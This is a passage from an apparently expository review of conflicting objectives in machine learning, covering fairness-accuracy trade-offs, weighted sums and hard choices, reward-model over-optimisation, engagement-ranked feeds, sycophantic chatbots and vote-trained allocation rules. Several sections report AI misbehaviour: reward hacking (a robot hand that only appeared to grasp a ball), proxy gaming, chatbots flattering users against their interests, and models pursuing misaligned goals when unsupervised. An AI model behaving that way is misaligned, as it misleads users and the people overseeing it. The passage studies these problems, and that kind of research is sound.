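*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested another common belief, that making a system fairer always makes it less accurate. It used four settings where an agency can help only some of those who need it. A county in Kansas could offer mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of going back to jail. San Jose had too few inspectors to visit all its blocks of flats each year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 pupils in one region most likely to drop out. The fourth setting was a hypothetical scheme to help 1,000 school projects on an American crowdfunding site. Accuracy was the share of the people, buildings or projects selected that turned out to have the problem. Fairness meant that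 those with the problem had the same chance of being selected whichever group they belonged to.

Uncorrected lists were far from fair. In Kansas, white people at risk were about 50% more likely to be listed than others at risk, and the largest gap, among Salvadoran pupils, was 250%. The researchers then gave each group its own score threshold, set on earlier data and tested on later data. The gaps shrank substantially, and accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

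Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that making the lists fairer reduced accuracy so little because places were scarce. When a list is short, the people just below the threshold are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it, so exchanging some of them makes little difference. They expect a greater loss of accuracy in programmes that reach further down the ranking, and left the explanation for later work to test. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) offer another explanation, that agencies see only a few combinations of fairness and accuracy when they look at a single model, and find better ones when they also vary the data, the population and the rest of the procedure.

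These results do not contradict the theorems, because the researchers equalised only one fairness criterion. They also studied programmes that offer help, and a tool that imposes penalties might behave differently. With other criteria, the loss of accuracy can be large. Dai and Xiao report a proof by Zhao and Gordon that if a system must flag the same share of each group, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For North and South, the error rates must therefore total at least 30 percentage points, however good the data are.

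Dai and Xiao argue that organisations should keep metrics that contradict one another, because the contradiction may reflect a real disagreement. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour equity (shares in proportion to contribution), while people from collectivist cultures put more weight on equality and need. Dropping a metric to make the rest consistent would exclude the people whose idea of fairness it expresses. In the arrears example, the false positive rate matters most to reliable payers in North, who would lose their main evidence if the office stopped reporting it. Dai and Xiao also argue that training on several conflicting measures makes it harder for a model to exploit the quirks of any one of them. However, the gain they cite came from training a model to label images and estimate depth in them, which is quite different from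 assessing fairness.

Contradictory metrics are useful for informing a decision, but the office still has to send letters to some applicants and not to others. Dai and Xiao recommend setting bands of acceptable inconsistency, but someone would have to decide how wide each band should be. Allowing a gap of ten points on one criterion and two on another is a judgement about which matters more.

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to the way the problem is set up. If the arrears software predicted perfectly, it would satisfy all the criteria at once, but it would still flag 500 people in North and 200 in South. If arrears are more common in North because of insecure work and past discrimination, the office would be placing a further burden on people because they were already disadvantaged. Green makes this argument about pretrial detention, where a perfect risk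 score would still send a larger share of black defendants to jail.

Green proposes a relational response, which reduces the disparity before anyone makes a decision, and a structural response, which reduces the harm that an unfavourable decision does. He illustrates them with the dispute over race in American college admissions. Better schooling for black children would narrow the gap in qualifications, and more routes to a comfortable life without a degree would make admission matter less. The housing office could take the structural route by offering flagged applicants a payment plan instead of demanding a guarantor, so that a wrongly flagged applicant would lose very little. Chouldechova makes a similar distinction, since her analysis of harm covers only cases in which a high score brings a penalty.

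Green accepts that anyone deciding about individuals in an unequal society still faces the mathematical conflict. Most of his remedies are also outside the software developers' control, and some decisions have high stakes because what is being allocated is scarce. With 400 flats for 3,000 households, the office can relax its guarantor rule, but only more flats would lower the stakes of the letting decision.

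### Weighted sums and the Pareto frontier

An office that accepts that its goals conflict needs a rule for choosing between them, usually a weighted sum. As discussed in the previous section, the wrong weights can do as much damage as leaving out a goal. Weighted sums also have a defect that better weights cannot fix.

Suppose the office scores three lettings policies on speed and on how much say tenants have. The first policy scores (10, 0), the second (0, 10), and the third, a compromise, (4, 4). If speed has a weight of *w* and tenants' say a weight of 1 − *w*, the weighted scores are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights select the compromise. Raising the weight on speed from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the choice from the second policy to the first.

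On a graph, a weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge, so it never selects the compromise at (4, 4), which lies below the straight line between the other two policies. A compromise at (6, 6) would lie above the line, and any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. For goals that add up over time, as speed does, rejecting (4, 4) is reasonable, because using the two extreme policies in alternate years averages (5, 5). Participation may not add up this way, since tenants who are shut out of every decision in odd-numbered years may not feel that they have half a say.

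Other rules do choose the compromise. One maximises the score of the lowest-scoring goal, which is 4 for the compromise and 0 for the other options. Requiring a score of at least 3 on each goal also leaves only the compromise. Both rules still involve judgement. The first ranks (4, 4) above (100, 3), and it depends on the units. If the office scored tenants' say out of 1,000, speed would nearly always have the lower score, so the rule would in effect maximise speed alone.

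Pareto methods avoid weights by keeping every option that no other option beats. A policy at (3, 4) would drop out because (4, 4) scores higher on speed and the same on say, but the three original policies all stay on the frontier. This helps discard bad options, but it becomes less useful as the number of goals grows, because an option stays if each rival does worse than it on at least one goal.

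De Unánue and Sobrino recommend satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. They compare a new system with what the organisation does now rather than with an ideal. In one of their examples, a system for reducing pretrial jailing counted as a success because it would leave fewer people in jail, and share the burden more fairly, than the court's existing rule. An organisation doesn't need weights when a change improves on current practice in every respect. If the housing office now scores (3, 3), it can adopt the compromise without settling how much speed is worth. If it now scores (5, 2), each of the three policies makes something worse, so the office needs weights to choose. De Unánue and Sobrino think stakeholders should set them, because choosing an objective or a fairness criterion is a political decision that technicians have no special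 authority to make.

### Conflicting objectives in language models

Developers of language models also want several things at once, such as answers that are helpful, true and safe. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) gives four conditions for a single score to be good enough: the objectives must be measurable, comparable on a common scale, stable across situations, and open to legitimate trade-offs. Writing code to pass a set of tests comes close to meeting these conditions, but giving medical advice does not, because a false answer could gain more points for being reassuring than it loses for being false.

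Zhou and colleagues want the system to work out what kind of problem it faces before it optimises anything. It would identify which objectives apply, whose interests count, and which objectives are hard constraints that no gain elsewhere can offset. For instance, a very helpful answer should not make it acceptable to reveal private data. The system's possible actions would include asking a question, refusing, admitting uncertainty and passing the matter to a person. This would deal with some of the failures of weighted sums. But the system would have to recognise which constraints apply in a new situation, and someone would need the authority to decide what the constraints are. Two hard constraints can also conflict.

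It is worth checking that two objectives conflict before negotiating a trade-off between them. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether developers could predict conflicts before training. They trained small language models from 2023 on helpfulness and one other objective, with a weight that set the balance between the two. Before this training, they measured how often the two objectives favoured different answers in the training data, and how the two objectives' scores for the model's own answers were correlated. They studied seven pairs, and trained one of them, helpfulness and length, in both directions.

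| Objective paired with helpfulness | Who rated the training data | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | People | −0.16 | 23% | One |
| Shorter answers | People | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | None |
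| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measurements predicted the results fairly well where people had rated the data. Where GPT-4 had rated the data, the measurements suggested that the objectives were compatible, but training never improved both. The trained models had started giving very long and repetitive answers, and the reward model gave these lower scores. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition, both scores rose in the GPT-4 pairs and hardly changed in the others. Much of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness therefore probably came from how the models wrote and how the reward model scored their answers.

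The experiment used one training run per setting, so the exact figures could change. It also tested two ways to serve people who want different balances without training a new model for each. Using the nearest existing model or blending two neighbouring models gave some coverage, but neither method consistently matched a model trained for the desired balance.

Most alignment research has paid little attention to the values its objectives are meant to represent. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They judged that 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not say whose values they meant.

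The sample favours these results to some extent. Smart and colleagues started from four highly cited works on training models with human feedback, collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and prioritised the most cited. They note that utility maximisation is built into that kind of training. Their raters agreed about measurability on 89% of papers and about utility maximisation on 84%, but about whether a paper treated value as single or plural on only 54%. The review is therefore better evidence about the field's dominant methods than about its philosophy.

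### Options that cannot be ranked

A utility function gives every option a number, so anyone who uses one assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness. It fails if some options are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother, who needed him. If the student finds neither option better, philosophers use the small improvement test to find out whether the two are equal. They imagine one option slightly improved, for example by letting him contribute a little more to the war effort. If the options had been exactly equal, this would make joining better than staying at home, so if he still has no preference, they were not equal.

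The housing board could run the same test on two policies, one with full appeal hearings and one with offers that arrive three months sooner. If the board can't rank them, and still can't after making the hearings policy a day faster, then the policies are not tied the way two bids at the same price are.

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI systems designed as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Wang calls this the Identification Problem. A weighted sum always yields a winner or a tie. A Pareto method keeps both options in a hard choice, but it can also keep both when they are equally good or when one is obviously better. For example, a policy that prevents fifty families from becoming homeless and one that shortens the application form by a line can both be on the Pareto frontier, although the choice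 between them is easy. Whether a choice is hard depends on how the options compare, not just on whether the goals differ in kind.

Wang describes a study of liver transplants by Bertsimas and colleagues (2020) that shows how far a frontier can help with a decision. Sharing donated livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but it lengthens transit and raises costs. The researchers simulated hundreds of versions of seven allocation schemes on American registry data. One version ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. For each version, they recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how ill the recipients were. They discarded any version that did worse than another on every measure and plotted the rest as a frontier.

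They left the choice among the remaining versions to policymakers. Once policymakers choose a formula, it ranks the patients for every liver automatically, so doctors don't have to decide each time how much regional equality is worth. That judgement is still in the formula, as the size of the distance penalty. The frontier shows what policymakers would give up by changing the penalty, but not whether two versions are equally good or whether no calculation can choose between them.

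According to Wang, the Identification Problem has three consequences. First, if no precise weighting of efficiency and fairness is correct, developers who have to supply one cannot align a system with what people value. Second, people may distrust a decision-maker that never finds a choice hard. This concerns trust more than trustworthiness, since a system could make sound decisions and still unsettle people. Third, systems that learn from human feedback rely on recorded choices, which are already an ambiguous guide to what people want. Hard choices make them more ambiguous, because someone who could not rank two options may have picked one at random or come to prefer it only after long thought.

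Language models complicate the argument because they readily describe choices as hard. Wang replies that they are predicting text in the role of a decision-maker, not weighing the options, and that training them to label hard choices reliably would require data that few people can supply. The first reply matters less when a model acts as an agent and its output determines what happens. Wang does not test the second reply, which is an empirical claim.

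As a remedy, Wang suggests giving the system several reward models, each with a different but defensible set of weights, and having it prefer an option only if every model ranks that option higher. Suppose that one policy scores (6, 4) and another (4, 6), and that any weight on the first goal from 0.4 to 0.6 is defensible. The models rank the policies differently, so the system reports a hard choice. If the first policy improves to (6.1, 4.1), the rankings still differ, as the small improvement test requires, but if it improves to (7, 5), every model ranks it higher. The office would still have to say which weights are defensible. And because every model uses a weighted sum, none would ever rank the (4, 4) compromise first.

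Someone who recognises a hard choice still has to settle it. People sometimes do this by deliberating until their priorities change. Sartre's student, for example, would have become a somewhat different person by deciding to fight. Wang argues that no known AI system can revise its own objectives in this way, and calls this the Resolution Problem. Even systems that modify their own reward models do so within a framework that people designed.

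It is not obvious that anyone should solve this problem, because a system that can revise its objectives is harder to predict and people may want to make some trade-offs themselves. The alternatives are to refer hard choices to a person, which is too slow for a self-driving car, or to pick at random. Random choice is quick and can be fair, as when a lottery decides between two families with equal claims to a flat. But when a decision reshapes someone's life, choosing at random may look like a refusal to take responsibility.

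### Whether hard choices only reflect ignorance

A minority of philosophers and decision theorists reject incommensurability. They hold that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, and that a choice feels hard only because we don't know which is true. Wang calls this view epistemicism and cites Paul Forrester for it.

The small improvement test does not refute this view. Suppose the hearings policy is slightly worse than the faster one, but the board can't tell. Making the hearings policy a day faster might or might not put it ahead, so the board would still have no preference. The test shows that the board does not regard the policies as exactly equal, but the board may simply be unsure which is better.

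Wang answers that Sartre's student would still be torn if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. But he could know all this and still not know how much his duty to his country matters compared with his duty to his mother, even if there is a correct answer. Thought experiments like this can't easily show which of the two views is right, because a person who lacks the answer feels the same whether or not one exists.

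The disagreement affects software design. If correct weights exist but nobody knows them, a system could reasonably average over the possibilities. If all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are equally likely, policies scoring (6, 4) and (4, 6) both average 5, and improving the first to (6.1, 4.1) makes it the better choice. If no correct weights exist, there is no special reason to follow the average, and Wang's system would be right to keep reporting a hard choice. Spending on further study is also easier to justify if there are correct weights to discover.

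The housing office can let a flat without settling whether correct weights exist. Nobody can supply them this year, so someone must choose which weights to use. The board can honestly say that it chose the weights, rather than present them as a technical finding. Combining the choices of many tenants is a further problem.

### Whether written principles avoid the problem

Developers can give a language model written principles instead of numerical weights. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model learns to follow a list of principles in ordinary language. This approach looks more promising than weights for goals such as justice, which people discuss in words.

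Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that an instruction to be helpful and harmless only states the conflict between the two, and the system must still decide in each case which takes priority. The housing office's charter has the same weakness. Wang adds that the training reduces the principles to a single score, which fixes the trade-offs at that stage. Keeping a Pareto frontier only postpones the choice. Spizzirri argues that when the system has to act, it must use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person.

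More detailed principles can settle some cases. If the charter said that no gain in speed justifies refusing an applicant a hearing, an officer would know what to do when those two goals conflicted. Tenants can also read and dispute such a rule more easily than a weight of 0.35 in a configuration file. But such rules cannot cover every case, and Spizzirri holds that any complete set would impose a ranking on values that have none. That conclusion rests on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that basic human values have no common measure, which an epistemicist would reject.

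Spizzirri sees the main danger in closure, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs. A widely used system can change what its principles mean. For example, a developer might train an assistant to act only with users' consent. As the assistant builds rapport with users, they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still obtains explicit approval, but that approval no longer protects users as the developer intended, and a rule that nobody can revise will not account for this change.

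Revision allows people to correct a bad trade-off, but it doesn't show which trade-off is right, and it gives considerable power to those who control it. Spizzirri also cites evidence that advanced models that are free to act pursue misaligned objectives more often than supervised tests suggest. This is a reason to distrust the tests, but the finding could hold even if human values had one correct weighting. Spizzirri does not claim to have shown that a system with open-ended, developing values can be built, and accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a narrow task and outside monitoring. The housing office's ranking software could be such a tool if someone checks its effects on applicants and has the authority to change its rules.

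## Experiments with systems tuned to approval and engagement

In theory, optimising a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. To test this, experimenters need a separate measure of the true goal, which the system doesn't optimise. They have built an artificial measure of the quality of a chatbot's answers, but to measure trust and social cohesion they have had to ask people.

### Reward models and a stand-in for the truth

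Developers would need a very large number of human judgements, collected throughout training, to find out when optimising a language model against a reward model stops helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the human judges with a second model.

They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model to score well on a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. This is like the housing office training a clerk on an experienced officer's decisions, letting the clerk rank applicants alone, and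 having the officer mark the rankings without telling the clerk.

The researchers optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the language model as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when the two systems give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. If *d* is the square root of the divergence and *R* is the change in the gold score, the results fit two formulas:

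R = d(α − βd) for best-of-*n* sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score rises by 1.25 until *d* reaches 2.5, then falls back to its starting value by the time *d* reaches 5. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000 well.

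Gao and colleagues think this fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. Ordinary random error in the proxy would not produce the fall. If true quality and the errors both followed bell curves with the same spread, half of every gain in the proxy score would be real, so the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy score and never fall.

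Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. The second formula also implies that developers could raise the final score by collecting fresh judgements during training and updating the proxy, though Gao and colleagues did not test this.

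Using a gold model is convenient, but it is also the main weakness of the design. The gap between the proxy and the gold model represents the gap between a reward model and people's ratings, and nothing in the experiment represents the gap between those ratings and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Because the raters approved, a perfect model of them would have approved too.

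Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite later evidence that the rise and fall also appears when developers train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. They also cite work in which researchers reduced the damage by combining several reward models or making a reward model deliberately pessimistic.

They ask how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Suppose that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with spread σ. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* different answers, and the most a developer can do is pick the best one. On average, the best of 2*M* random draws lies no more than σ√(2 log 2*M*) above the mean, so the data limit the gain however hard the system optimises. The permitted divergence *K* from the original model sets a limit of the same form. The achievable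 gain is therefore roughly proportional to √min(log *M*, *K*), and *K* should grow in step with log *M*, because a smaller *K* leaves some of the data unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The judge in these experiments was also a model, so the robot hand would have passed here too.

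### Social media feeds

Ranking software on social media predicts which posts a user will click, share or linger over, and shows those first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets the platform's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets, which were presented in random order.

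Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of the typical spread of the answers. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD each. After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Users liked the engagement tweets a little more overall (0.06 SD) but liked the political ones less (0.18 SD). Twitter had found in internal tests that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what these users wanted to read about politics.

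Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see among the same twenty or so. This list was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement list. But almost all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same, and users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those after the engagement list.

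A small change to the rule avoided this. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied, and the first version of the list broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, such hostility fell sharply and users did not see more of their own side's content. The list still matched users' stated preferences equally well, because the change affected only tweets that the user had rated equally.

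The study could not show whether any of this lasts. Users judged each tweet on the spot, which differs from scrolling past it, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and engagement ranking had picked about half of it. A platform with thousands of posts to choose from might have found civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

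Lasting attitudes have proved harder to change. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources, and neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) thought such changes were too diffuse, so in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* they targeted hostile posts directly. They used a language model to score political posts on X (formerly Twitter) for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) had introduced the method and reported online experiments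 on it with 1,380 and 558 people.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the new study, which used a browser extension to re-rank their feeds. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others. Each group had its own control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team didn't remove any posts because people might have seen removal as censorship.

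Participants whose feeds moved hostile posts down saw 91% fewer of them than their control group, and ended 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more hostile posts ended 2.48 degrees cooler (−4.79 to −0.17). Either effect could be close to zero, but finding opposite effects from opposite changes is more convincing than either result alone. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 while people were reading. The survey after the experiment found no such difference, so the emotional effect was probably brief.

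Neither change significantly affected time on X, the number of visits, or how often people liked and reposted what they saw. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, but their figures don't rule out a larger one. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group, and people who saw more of them reposted 1.07%, against 0.52%. Those gaps could be chance in a study of this size, but if they were real, they would be large enough to matter to a platform.

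Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger and longer test. They compared five new rankings with the default one among 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Two of the rankings moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value, which resembles the idea behind X's Community Notes. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

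Taken together, the five rankings lowered an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, enough to undo about two and a half years of its average growth in the United States. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which counts as an improvement on the index, though hardly anyone would make it a goal in itself.

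General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even the ranking that added news did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

The change in engagement was small and varied by platform. Users spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. That suggests X's own ranking could have been changed to improve social cohesion without reducing engagement. However, the extension recorded only desktop use, and most people use social media on their phones, so total time might have changed differently.

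Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mostly because of the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. Two of the five rankings clearly reduced hostility. Adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD, and moving constructive posts up and outrage down reduced it by 0.042 SD without significantly worsening users' experience. The second of these also increased social trust, which makes it the most promising of the five, although its effect on hostility was not statistically distinguishable from that of moving constructive posts up alone.

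These effects are small and were found among many outcomes. Three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and the results for hostility and social trust were significant only at the usual 5% level. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and the last survey had only 3,739 responses.

Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who post for a living would have a reason to be more constructive. Some might instead learn which phrases the software classifies as compassionate and add them to the same attacks. The experiment couldn't test either possibility because it changed too few feeds to give people a reason to adapt their posts.

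### Chatbots that take the user's side

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually give only their own side, and they also rate the answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. The models were in use by mid-2025, so the figure may not describe newer ones.

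Two experiments tested how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people read one of four disputes from the forum, imagined themselves as the writer, and saw an answer that either took the writer's side or agreed with the readers' verdict. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that users criticised for flattery after an update in 2025. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as justified in one group and as unjustified in the other. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' average answers were with the sycophantic version.

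| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's moral character | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologise, put things right or change one's own behaviour. In the second experiment, it was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic model, probably because that model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The measures a developer would normally collect all rose, so training on them would favour the sycophantic model. Participants also called it fair or objective about as often as the other model.

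The second experiment compared a sycophantic model with one instructed to find fault, and no group talked to a neutral adviser, so the differences in the table mix the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. No one independent judged the participants' conflicts, and some people may have been right not to apologise. The first experiment is stronger on this point because the forum's readers had given a verdict, but its participants only imagined they had something to lose. Both experiments measured what people intended straight after a single answer or conversation, with no follow-up on who apologised or who still trusted the model a month later.

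### Whether a system can aim at trust

The social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some states are essentially by-products, which people can reach only while aiming at something else. Sleep and spontaneity are examples, because trying hard to achieve either one prevents it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that institutions should try to be trustworthy and give people the means to judge whether they are, rather than aim for more trust, because it is a mistake to trust people who don't deserve it.

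Together, the two ideas are an argument against using trust as an objective. Trust worth having is a by-product of being trustworthy, so a system that optimises for measured trust can raise the measure without becoming more trustworthy.

In the sycophancy experiments, people gave a model higher ratings for moral trust, including truthfulness and integrity, when it was instructed to side with them whatever they had done. The instructions didn't mention trust, but a system trained to raise these ratings would have learned to agree. This result differs from Elster's examples, which suggest that trying to win trust should defeat itself, as trying to impress people often does once they notice. The participants, however, did not know about the instructions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might turn away from a model once they could see its flattery, which would be closer to Elster's examples,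 but they did not test this.

O'Neill's distinction is better supported, because trust scores went up while the advice got worse, at least in the imagined disputes. The housing portal's "progressing well" message would raise trust scores in the same way.

In a milder case, social trust rose in Stray and colleagues' experiment even though none of the five rankings targeted it, which is consistent with the by-product argument. The survey could not show, however, whether other people deserved the extra 1.7 points of trust. The same question arises with *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024), which also reports an increase in perceived trustworthiness. Re-ranking changes which comments people read first but doesn't make the people who wrote them more reliable.

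A developer could reply that this discredits only a crude measure taken too early. The developer could wait until a month after the chat to ask for a rating, when the user has acted on the advice and seen what happened. The developer could also check the model's factual claims, or ask the friend on the other side of the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues themselves want developers to look beyond immediate satisfaction to longer-term benefits.

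Such measures would be slower and more expensive to collect, so there would be fewer of them, but the loss may be acceptable. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, replacing a million instant ratings with 10,000 delayed ones would lower the ceiling on what training can achieve by only about 18%. That would be worthwhile if the delayed ratings were much closer to what people want.

However, delay helps only with harm that the user eventually discovers. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologising to a friend, she may lose the friend and never learn that an apology would have been enough. A month later she may still be grateful for the advice and rate it highly again. More reflection doesn't remove every bias either. When Milli and colleagues asked users directly what they wanted to see, the users still accepted attacks on the other side. The friend's view would provide some of the missing information,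 but the friend may be just as biased, and few users would let a company ask.

Where someone can check the facts, it makes more sense to measure trustworthiness and let trust follow. Charming an applicant doesn't improve the housing office's record of meeting its deadlines and correcting its errors. That record is still a proxy for trustworthiness, because the office could meet every deadline by promising very little. Applicants would need to see the promises as well as the record.

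## Experiments in which cooperation, votes or agreement were the objective

People can cast a vote, share money or endorse a statement within an hour, so researchers can count these acts and train a system on them, though trust itself may be a poor thing to aim at directly. Google DeepMind has done this in several experiments. One system learned to divide money to win players' votes, and another learned to allocate a shared resource to maximise players' total earnings. A third wrote statements for a group to endorse. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews related attempts to design auctions and taxes.

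### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used an online investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, players receive coins, decide how many to put into a common fund, and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player, called the head player, receives 10 coins a round. The other three, the tail players, all receive the same amount, which the researchers set at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

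The rival rules came from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share of the fund. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, so that nobody gains from starting with more coins. Suppose the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each tail player puts in both of her coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

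| Rule | Head player gets back | Each tail player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player who puts in one more coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, and people's contributions under it fell from round to round. The libertarian rule encourages contributions but preserves the inequality the players started with. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player in the example loses half of what he put in. Real head players did not increase their contributions during the game, which left less for everyone.

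Training a system on live games would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people, using pilot games with about 4,000 participants. These virtual players also needed a way to vote. The pilots had shown that votes depended mainly on payouts relative to the coins a player received, so the probability that a virtual player would vote for rule A over rule B was

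p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A is the sum, over the ten rounds under rule A, of the player's payout divided by her coins for that round, and r_B is the same for rule B. If r_A is 1 higher than r_B, the player votes for A about 80% of the time. A difference of 1 takes 10 extra coins over the game for the head player, but only 2 for a tail player who receives 2 coins a round. A system that maximises these votes therefore has a reason to favour the poorer players, even though nobody told it to reduce inequality.

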